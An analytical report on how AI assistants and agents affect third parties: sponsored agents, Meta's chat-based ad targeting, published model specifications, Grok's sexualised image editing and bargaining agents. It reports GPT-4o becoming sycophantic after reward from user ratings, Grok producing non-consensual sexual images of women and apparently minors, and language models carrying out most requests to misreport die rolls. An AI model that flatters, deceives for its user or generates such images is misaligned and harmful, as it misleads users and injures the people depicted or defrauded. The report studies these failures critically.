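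OpenAI's sponsored agents, which it began testing in September, fall somewhere in between. They "let people start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent after clicking an ad", according to the company's description, quoted in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026). OpenAI builds the agent from the business's instructions and product list. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that since November, businesses have also been able to offer the same agent without paying, so that users can reach it through ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations as well as through an ad.

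The promise about independent answers is intact, because the agent is in a separately labelled chat that the user chooses to open. That label is harder to miss than the small link in the experiment. But the persuasive model in this chat works for the seller, and the user may have come straight from an assistant that worked for the user. *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues, compares chatbot advertising to influencers promoting products to followers who trust them. The comparison fits this format better than it fits a labelled box under an answer.

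Benji Shomair, who runs this part of OpenAI's business, told reporters that early tests had shown promising results, particularly in the depth of conversations between consumers and businesses. Conversation depth is closer to a measure of engagement than anything in the March update. Businesses can see the themes of these conversations, but only OpenAI has the transcripts. If a business's agent told a shopper something false about a competitor's product, neither the business nor the competitor would see it.

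### Meta's use of chats to personalise feeds

A company can earn advertising money from an assistant without showing ads in it. In October 2025, Meta, whose assistant had more than a billion monthly users, announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the posts, short videos and ads they see on its other apps (Meta, 2025). Tang and Shin report that Meta has since begun showing the personalised ads.

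*Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Meta AI users can't opt out of this use of their conversations, though Meta automatically excludes some. Particle.news' *Meta to Use Meta AI Chat Conversations to Personalize Feeds and Ads* lists politics, religion, health and sexual orientation among the topics that Meta says it will not use to target ads. It also reports that the first rollout left out the European Union.

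Chats can improve the predictions of users' reactions that decide a feed's order, even if the company doesn't change how it weights those reactions. Suppose a man complains to Meta AI about his neighbours' noisy parties. Nobody else sees the conversation, but if it helps the software predict that he will comment on an angry post about bad neighbours, that post moves up his feed, and his comment may then help spread it to other people. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, and the exclusions may prevent the worst cases.

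The privacy of a chat is therefore a weaker safeguard than it first appears when the same company runs both products. Other people can't read what the man wrote, but it can still affect what he reads and reacts to, and what the feed shows them.

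## Written rules for model behaviour and the GPT-4o update

Neither subscriptions nor advertising gives an assistant's developer a reason to take losses to third parties into account. The developer can still add rules about such losses to its model specification and train the model to follow them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their model specifications.

OpenAI announced the first draft of its specification in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The February 2025 version ran to 63 pages, up from 10, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*. The latest revision dates from 29 October 2026. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution*, whose main author is Amanda Askell. OpenAI writes mainly for people who want to understand or dispute its choices, while Anthropic addresses its text to the model.

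### Harm to people outside the conversation

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's goals, but says these goals are not instructions to the model. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users.

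Outsiders therefore get most of their protection from hard rules that neither developers nor users can override. These rules mostly prohibit behaviour that is illegal or could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm. For other requests, the 11 April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers unless a request falls into a specific category that calls for refusal or extra caution.

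In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI says the model should write the plan, not dwell on whether the user can justify the business ethically. Tobacco harms many people who aren't in the conversation, but selling it is legal, and OpenAI leaves the decision to the user. It argues that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This is a serious reason, because a bias in one model can reach many people.

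In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI pays more attention to people other than the user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI now describes minimising harm as including the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and one of its five core values, care, covers the circumstances of the people affected. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a new example in which ChatGPT writes a birthday invitation to ramen and mini-golf for a user's friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking, without mentioning his sobriety. In another example, a user wants an airline to cancel a $150 change fee by any means, and the model may not invent a death in the family even when it finds that only bereaved passengers get an exception.

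The same revision weakened one protection, at least on paper. OpenAI's rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions used to have the highest level of authority. It is now a user-level principle, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) also reports, so a user can override it with an explicit instruction. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and regretted the change, but cited an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do.

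Anthropic distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should follow and people, such as third parties, whose interests it should consider. The company compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want "but won't violate safety codes that protect others". Within those limits, it asks Claude to weigh how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are, whether they consented, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only help someone else cause it. It also warns that refusing has downsides and is never automatically the safe choice.

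A large enough benefit can outweigh the considerations on Anthropic's list, but not OpenAI's hard rules. Suppose a landlord asks a model for a lawful but frightening letter to make an elderly tenant leave. None of OpenAI's hard rules obviously applies, though its model might mention the consequences. Two of Anthropic's considerations, vulnerability and consent, count against writing the letter as asked, but Claude might still write it.

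Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgment makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate than relying on rules. Judgment makes Claude more likely to take the tenant into account, but it also makes it harder for her to show afterwards that Claude did something wrong.

### Flattery and engagement

Both companies tell their models not to flatter. In February 2025 OpenAI was already asking its models to give the same factual answer however a user phrases the question, and to give honest feedback instead of unearned praise, 24 Канал reports. In one example that thezvi quotes from the current version of OpenAI's rules, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both the supporters' and the critics' views, and should not assume the user wants a partisan account unless the user asks for one. A model that followed this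 rule would not tailor political answers as ChatGPT did in the *AI Pandering* audit.

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, or to give vague answers to placate people. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and of making people's opinions more alike, because Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This guidance directly addresses the problem of a shared political tilt, but it doesn't define how large a tilt is acceptable.

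OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and contrasts this with media built to hold people's attention. Both promises concern the user's interests and don't cover an assistant that serves its user well at someone else's expense.

The advice on quarrels has a similar gap. In the October revision, OpenAI suggests that the model help a user think before sending an angry email, because the user might later regret it. If the user would never regret the email, the recipient's protection depends on the vaguer value of care. Anthropic likewise introduces its warning against sycophancy as part of its concern for the user's wellbeing.

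### How a text becomes behaviour

A specification has no effect on a model until the developer turns it into training data or scores. The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on ideal answers that follow the specification. OpenAI explained in its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) that it intended the first draft as guidance for researchers and data labellers.

Labellers can also compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one that better follows the document. The developer can train a preference model on these choices instead of on users' ratings. Alternatively, a grader, usually another language model, can score an answer against a rule. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the written rules before it answers.

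When a man asks whether he was right to shout at his sister, the labeller or grader has only his account. They can imagine the sister's position and mark down an answer that ignores her, but nobody finds out whether she got an apology. Users can take part in training directly through their ratings, while the specification brings in outsiders through other people's estimates of their interests. This is still an improvement on a feed's ranking score, but outsiders cannot correct a bad estimate.

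The effect of the estimate also depends on its weight. In a simple version with two signals, the reward for an answer is

reward = (1 − *w*) × rule score + *w* × user score

where *w* is the weight on what users like. The scores below are invented.

| Answer to the brother | Rule score | User score | Reward at *w* = 0.3 | Reward at *w* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He was partly in the wrong | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
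| He was right | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The flattering answer scores 0.3 higher with users and 0.2 lower on the rule, so it has the higher combined score once *w* exceeds 0.4. The developer can raise *w* past that point without changing the specification. Real training uses more signals and may combine them differently, but the same problem arises whenever a rule conflicts with user approval.

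### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. It explained the problem a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

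OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its general tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

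Over the following weekend the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

The documented harm fell mainly on users. OpenAI wrote that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it was concerned about users' mental health and emotional dependence. Anger and impulsive actions can hurt other people, but OpenAI does not describe the update harming anyone other than users. The case therefore shows that a user metric can override a written rule, but it is not evidence of harm to third parties.

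OpenAI corrected the mistake within days partly because the flattery was obvious to users. An update that made ChatGPT subtly more likely to side with users against absent relatives might not have drawn complaints. In the experiments on personal advice, a less warm tone did not significantly change the reply's effect on people's willingness to make amends.

OpenAI was still working to make its models less flattering 18 months later. On 29 October 2026, the day it published the revised Model Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce "overly flattering language", according to the release notes reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The update applied to people on the free and Go plans and to those who hadn't signed in, but the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change.

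### Meta's internal standards

At Meta, the written rules were part of the problem. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also allowed it to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about living public figures if it stated that the stories were untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said the passages on children were mistaken and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

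A child in such a conversation is a user, so that harm occurs within the chat. The racist arguments and false stories can also harm the people they describe, who never took part, because a user can share them with or without the disclaimer. Reuters' report doesn't establish how often Meta's chatbots produced such material. But a model that followed these standards perfectly could have produced it, so a high score for following the rules would not have shown that those people were protected.

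Outsiders also couldn't object to rules they hadn't seen. Meta withdrew the passages on children after journalists obtained them, which suggests it would have struggled to defend them in public. A published specification can also contain bad rules, but the company has to be willing to publicly acknowledge them as its own.

### How closely models follow their specifications

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave. For each statement, its software generated prompts to elicit the relevant behaviour, adapting them as it went, and language models then judged whether the answers complied. One statement is that a model should be "rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1 broke it by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement.

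The researchers checked whether a developer's published text, its model's answers and the verdicts of its own models acting as judges were consistent with one another. They found gaps of up to 20%. The test can miss a fault that the answering model and the judge share. For example, if a developer's models all tend to accept the user's account of a quarrel, the judge may approve an answer that was unfair to the absent person.

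OpenAI published its own test, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. It tries to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible, with a few representative prompts for each. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s, in percent. In earlier generations, models that reason before answering, such as o3, complied clearly more often than those that don't, such as GPT-4o. The company interprets the results as a real improvement, though judging older models by newer rules slightly exaggerates it.

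The prompts cover the document's contents rather than the mix of things people ask in a day, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that 15% of conversations break the rules. An average also doesn't show which rules a model breaks. If 5 rules out of 100 protect outsiders, a model that breaks all 5 and follows the rest scores 95%. OpenAI reports results for each section of the document, but protections for outsiders appear in several sections, including those on safety limits, honesty and side effects.

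The first version of the test also left out images and what OpenAI calls "agentic settings", so the published scores did not cover the uses where the model's own actions matter most.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the document. The document usually describes behaviour the company hopes to achieve within three months, so the models often don't yet behave that way. Training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the document, as it did with GPT-4o, and can never cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in an unfamiliar case. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the October revision either, and says it is exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

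### Public rules and hidden objectives

Social media companies such as Facebook and X have also long published rules on what users may not post, and they remove some of the posts that break them. A separate ranking score decided the order of all the posts that the rules allowed, and a hostile post could be both allowed and popular. The angry accusation that outscored the graduation photo in the earlier example needn't have broken any rule. Someone who objected to its position in the feed could not cite the content rules, and the public learned Facebook's ranking weights only because a whistleblower disclosed them.

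A model specification is closer to the training objective because the developer can score answers against it during training. The developer can therefore discourage answers that are lawful but unfair, rather than only removing the worst ones afterwards. In response to the social media comparison, defenders of published specifications can fairly say that these documents govern the output itself and give outsiders a standard to test it against.

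The second part of this reply is particularly strong because, as OpenAI points out, published rules help people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. If a researcher shows that ChatGPT flatters users, OpenAI can't plausibly defend the flattery as intended. OpenAI also publishes a record of changes to the rules, so thezvi could identify the weaker rule on side effects within days, whereas Facebook's changes to the weight of the angry emoji took years to become public.

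The published texts are incomplete, however. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) notes that OpenAI's usage policies override the Model Spec if the two conflict. Anthropic may train Claude on more specific guidelines without publishing them widely, though it says they must be consistent with the constitution. It also has specialised models that the constitution doesn't fully fit. Neither the Model Spec nor the constitution specifies how much weight training gives to users' approval, so an outsider can show that a model broke a rule but not that the developer valued something else more.

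Some rules are much easier to test than others. A few hundred simulated calls to an airline would show whether a model falsely claims a bereavement. It is harder to test whether a model considers the circumstances of everyone affected, since people disagree about what the landlord's letter should say and therefore about what counts as failing. This makes the most general promises to outsiders the hardest for them to enforce.

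People other than the user have had some say in OpenAI's Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. Their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. Survey respondents can judge an answer from the point of view of someone else it affects, while a thumbs-up button collects only the user's view. OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

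Even when a rule is precise, someone has to test for breaches and someone needs the authority to stop a release. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, although anyone who had read the rules it published in February could have written one. Outsiders could have run such a test only after the update reached the public.

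## Grok's image editing on X

Meta uses private chats to personalise a public feed, while on X the assistant posts in the feed itself. Grok has its own account there, so a user can ask it for something in a public reply and everyone can see what it produces. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok.

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could have Grok remove a person's clothes, add a bikini or put them in a sexual pose. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media report from May 2025 that Grok would already undress women in public on X. The New York Times (2026) reported that within days of the December launch, the new images outnumbered the sexualised deepfakes collected on other websites.

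### Counting the images

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images. In 53% of them, people wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed what Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

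Two later estimates cover a longer period. The New York Times estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it says Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Scaling up gives

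12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

| Count | Period | Who the images show | Sexualised images per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oh | 24 hours | Anyone | 160,000 |
| The New York Times | 9 days | Women | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 11 days | Men, women and children | 270,000 |

The two larger estimates are closer than their headline totals suggest, because CCDH's 3 million includes almost 2 million images of women.

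If CCDH drew its sample at random, chance would shift its estimate of 3 million sexualised images by only about 30,000 either way. Its definition of "sexualised" affects the total far more. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or prompts, or determined whether anyone consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The total therefore includes any images users made of themselves, and it isn't a count of victims.

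CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less precise. It implies that about 101 images in the sample appeared to show children, so sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls these images child sexual abuse material. Some may well have been, but CCDH's count doesn't establish how many met a legal definition.

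### From a request to a public image

A typical case combined features of feeds and assistants.

| Step | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| A woman posts a photo of herself and strangers see it | Feeds |
| A stranger replies, asking Grok in plain words to put her in a bikini | Feeds (the public reply) and assistants (the plain-language request) |
| xAI's model makes the image | Assistants |
| Grok's account posts the image publicly | Feeds |
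| Other users see the request and the result, and try it themselves | Feeds |

Grok's main effect was to remove the need for a willing person with the right skills. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a 2026 study of 4chan, examined a forum where users ask for fake nudes and other users make them. Over 41 days it collected 80,366 posts containing images or videos, or about 2,000 a day. Grok produced about 420,000 images a day by CCDH's count, more than 200 times that number. The comparison is rough because both totals include harmless pictures.

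X's feed supplied both the photos and the audience. In a private chat, a man could make the same image of a colleague, but he would have to share it himself to humiliate her in public. On X, Grok posted the image publicly in its reply.

Imitation is the hardest step to document. The Daily Aus reports that Musk drew attention to the feature by reposting generated images of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis. Grok's output may also have grown rapidly. A legal complaint described by ABA Journal puts it at more than 4.4 million images in nine days, while CCDH estimates 4.6 million in eleven. If the nine days fall within the eleven, Grok made nearly 500,000 images a day during them and about 100,000 a day on the other two. Users copying what they saw in their feeds would explain the difference, but so would news coverage. Because the estimates count images rather than views,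 they also don't show how much X's ranking contributed.

### Limits, blocks and investigations

On 2 January, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that neither xAI nor Musk had officially acknowledged the problem. Grok had posted an apology for an image of two young girls, but only because a user asked it to write one. The next day, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted another post from Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them."

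X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. A paywall may deter casual users and make the remaining ones easier to identify, but it doesn't protect people whose photos subscribers edit. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on undressing people in images. These applied to users in countries where such content is illegal, according to heise online's *Media report*.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that others remained available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented.

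Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) notes that some bans ended after the company introduced safety measures.

The British regulator, Ofcom, wrote to X on 5 January, demanded an answer by 9 January and opened an investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case was still open in October. The regulator had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

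In January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X never mentioned Grok as a risk in its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In early December 2026 the Commission had not yet reached a decision.

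### Downloads during the scandal

Downloads of Grok's separate app rose in the same weeks. The daily average from 1 to 19 January was 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Big Technology reports a rise from around 500,000 a day in late December to nearly 1 million in early January. Monthly downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, after X had restricted the feature, according to AppMagic figures cited by Social Media Today.

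This timing is consistent with the images attracting users, but none of the figures proves that they did. People could make the images on X without downloading the Grok app. More than half of the 19 days in the Sensor Tower comparison came after X put the feature behind a paywall. The publicity alone could also have made people curious about Grok.

Still, a company that watched only downloads would have seen no reason to stop. ForkLog's summary of the Washington Post's reporting says that Musk had introduced "user activity seconds" as a measure of success at xAI and had demanded that the chatbot become more popular. Dodds reports in *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn* that former employees blame the scandals on his drive to dominate the market for sexual AI content. Vergnolle cites reporting that the team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of 2025. These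 accounts come largely from insiders, but they describe a company that pursued a narrow metric hard and assigned few people to look for what that metric did not capture.

### Hosted posts and generated images in US law

If someone makes a fake nude with other software and posts it on X, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely shields X from lawsuits over it, because somebody else provided the content. But the law also treats anyone responsible for creating or developing content, even in part, as a provider of that content. Courts must therefore decide whether a company whose model turns a user's prompt into an image has created the image or only hosts it.

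Musk holds users responsible. In a January post, he said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and xAI has since sued a user over alleged child sexual abuse material, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. On this view, Grok is a tool like a photo editor. The writer and influencer Ashley St. Clair, who is suing xAI over images of herself, disagrees. She argues in her complaint, quoted by The Verge (2026), that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation."

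A 2008 federal appeals court ruling offers some support to both sides. The court held that the flat-sharing site Roommates.com lost its protection for answers it required users to give, such as whether they would live with children, but kept it for what they wrote in an open comments box. A prompt is like the comments box because users can type anything in it. But Roommates.com did not turn users' comments into something new, whereas xAI's model produces the unlawful part from a user's few words and perhaps a photo.

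In Bouck v. Meta, a more recent case about advertisements, the judge allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, write that a plaintiff in a false advertising case who treats the platform as a mere host must show that it knew advertisers were misusing its tool. If the plaintiff treats the platform as a creator instead, they say, it is enough to show that the platform provided the tool that generated the ad.

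That would be a large change, but the ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. It doesn't bind other courts, and the appeals court may never endorse it (Katten, *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026). When the Grok scandal broke, Swift thought it far from certain that this case would settle the question (*Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, 2026).

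Lawsuits against xAI may give courts a chance to rule on Grok's image editing. A class action filed in California on 23 January alleges that the company knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, alleging that Grok turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material, according to Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026).

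Several of the Grok suits also allege defective design or negligence, which would let plaintiffs challenge the product rather than an individual image. Plaintiffs make similar arguments against social media companies, so the legal gap between feeds and assistants is narrower than Section 230 alone suggests. Even if xAI lost Section 230 protection, the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the company broke some other law.

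British law depends much less on who made the image. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that AI content users share on a social platform counts as user content, so the platform has the same duties as it does for content a person made. A chatbot can fall outside the law if it talks only to its own user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Building an assistant into a feed therefore subjects it to rules that don't apply to some private assistants.

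### The EU ban and the speed of correction

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate content without the consent of the person shown. Companies cannot sell these systems or put them into service in the EU, and nobody may use them there. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the ban also covers general image tools without adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. This is the part most relevant to Grok, which has many legitimate uses.

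Unlike a duty to remove posts, the safeguard rule applies before anyone has been hurt. It also gives outsiders a direct remedy. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, individuals can complain to the authorities or go straight to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The woman in the picture can seek this remedy without having an account with the company or persuading its users to give bad ratings.

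Enforcement has started slowly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators they needed. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not vigorously enforced the Digital Services Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the politicians behind the ban, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. An advantage of his approach is that a regulator can test a model for missing safeguards without first tracing how an image spread.

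X restricted the feature 11 days after launching it, whereas Facebook took more than two years after its 2018 ranking change to stop rewarding angry reactions. No court or regulator had ruled against Grok when X acted. The threat of legal action may have contributed, since X introduced the paywall around Ofcom's deadline, but press coverage was also growing at the time. Formal decisions have been much slower. The evidence that Grok kept making such images suggests that a quick first response can leave much of the problem unsolved.

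Faster legal exposure probably makes this kind of harm more likely to be corrected. The victim can show a court the original photo and the altered one, and can trace the altered one to Grok's account. Many countries also already prohibit such images. A voter who thinks a feed has made her neighbours more hostile has no comparable evidence to bring to court.

Part of this advantage came from the feed, where posts were public, so victims could find the images and researchers could count them. KQED reports that one plaintiff in the California case posted a photo on 1 January and says she found at least six altered versions over the next two days. Another plaintiff, who is not alleged to use X, learned on 26 February that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material.

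## Agents that bargain, sell and write for their users

Someone who pays too much to a stranger's AI agent usually has nothing to compare the price with, unlike a woman who finds an altered photo of herself and can compare it with the original. The agent may have done exactly what its user wanted, within its instructions, and the buyer may have left satisfied.

### A sale with ten dollars at stake

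A student wants to sell her bike and would accept anything above $40. A buyer would pay up to $80. At a price of *P* she gains *P* − 40 and he gains 80 − *P*, so their combined gain is

(*P* − 40) + (80 − *P*) = 40

whatever the price. If she haggles herself, they settle on $60. Her agent gets $70. She is $10 better off and he is $10 worse off, but only she rates the agent, so the company that runs it records a gain.

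Giving the buyer an agent doesn't necessarily fix this. Say he uses a weaker model from the same company. It pays $70, which is under his limit, so he gives it a good rating too. The company now gets feedback from everyone involved but still doesn't learn about his loss, because he never sees the $60 deal a better agent would have got him.

An A/B test would mislead the company further. Suppose it gives a random half of its users a stronger agent that wins $10 from any weaker one, and users trade with each other at random. Half of the stronger agents' deals are with weaker ones, so upgraded users gain an average of $5 per deal and the others lose $5. The test therefore shows a gain of $10 per deal. Once everyone has the upgrade, the agents are evenly matched again and the gain disappears.

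If an agent wins its user $10 by bargaining honestly, that is ordinary commerce, and few people would say the other party was harmed. It looks worse if the agent invented a rival bidder to get the money, or if the same people always end up with the weaker agent.

### Trades between employees' agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market with unequal agents. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person got $100 to spend. Claude agents then posted listings and haggled over Slack without checking back with anyone.

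Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged goods based on only one run, an all-Opus one in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
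| --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Perceived fairness of deals (1 to 7, with 4 fair to both sides) | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The mean price was about $20, so using the better model gained a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of the price. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

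Participants hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from the Opus run and 11 preferred those from the Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. They had seen their results from all four runs, whereas an ordinary customer would see the results of only one.

The price gaps are stronger evidence than the ratings. Nobody exchanged goods based on the mixed runs, so people were rating trades that never took place, although they didn't yet know which run was real. The participants were also colleagues trading cheap possessions at the company that makes Claude, an unusually friendly market.

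In this trial, telling a weak agent to bargain hard didn't make up for its weakness. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on how much people sold or on the prices they paid. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand.

### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would use their agents to cheat, which Anthropic didn't test. Volunteers in the United States saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

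| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine, with a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By a machine, trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A repeat with 801 people, in which delegation was optional, gave very similar results. People cheated most when they could leave the details to the machine and didn't have to state the lie explicitly.

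The 15% figure rests on a stricter standard than it sounds, since only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accurate end, counted as honest. But telling an agent to get the best deal it can is more like turning that dial than writing rules.

When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. The human agents were paid to follow instructions, yet they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible. Four language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in a second task, where participants owed 35% of their earnings to the Red Cross and a false report cost the charity money.

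In a test of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness did little to stop three of the four models from misreporting die rolls. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. This is a reason to test the broad commitments in a model specification on specific tasks, but it doesn't show that they fail, because they enter through training as well as through prompts. Newer models may also refuse more often.

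In a supplementary experiment, people picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If users choose agents by results, competition could favour agents that cheat for them, even if no developer intends it.

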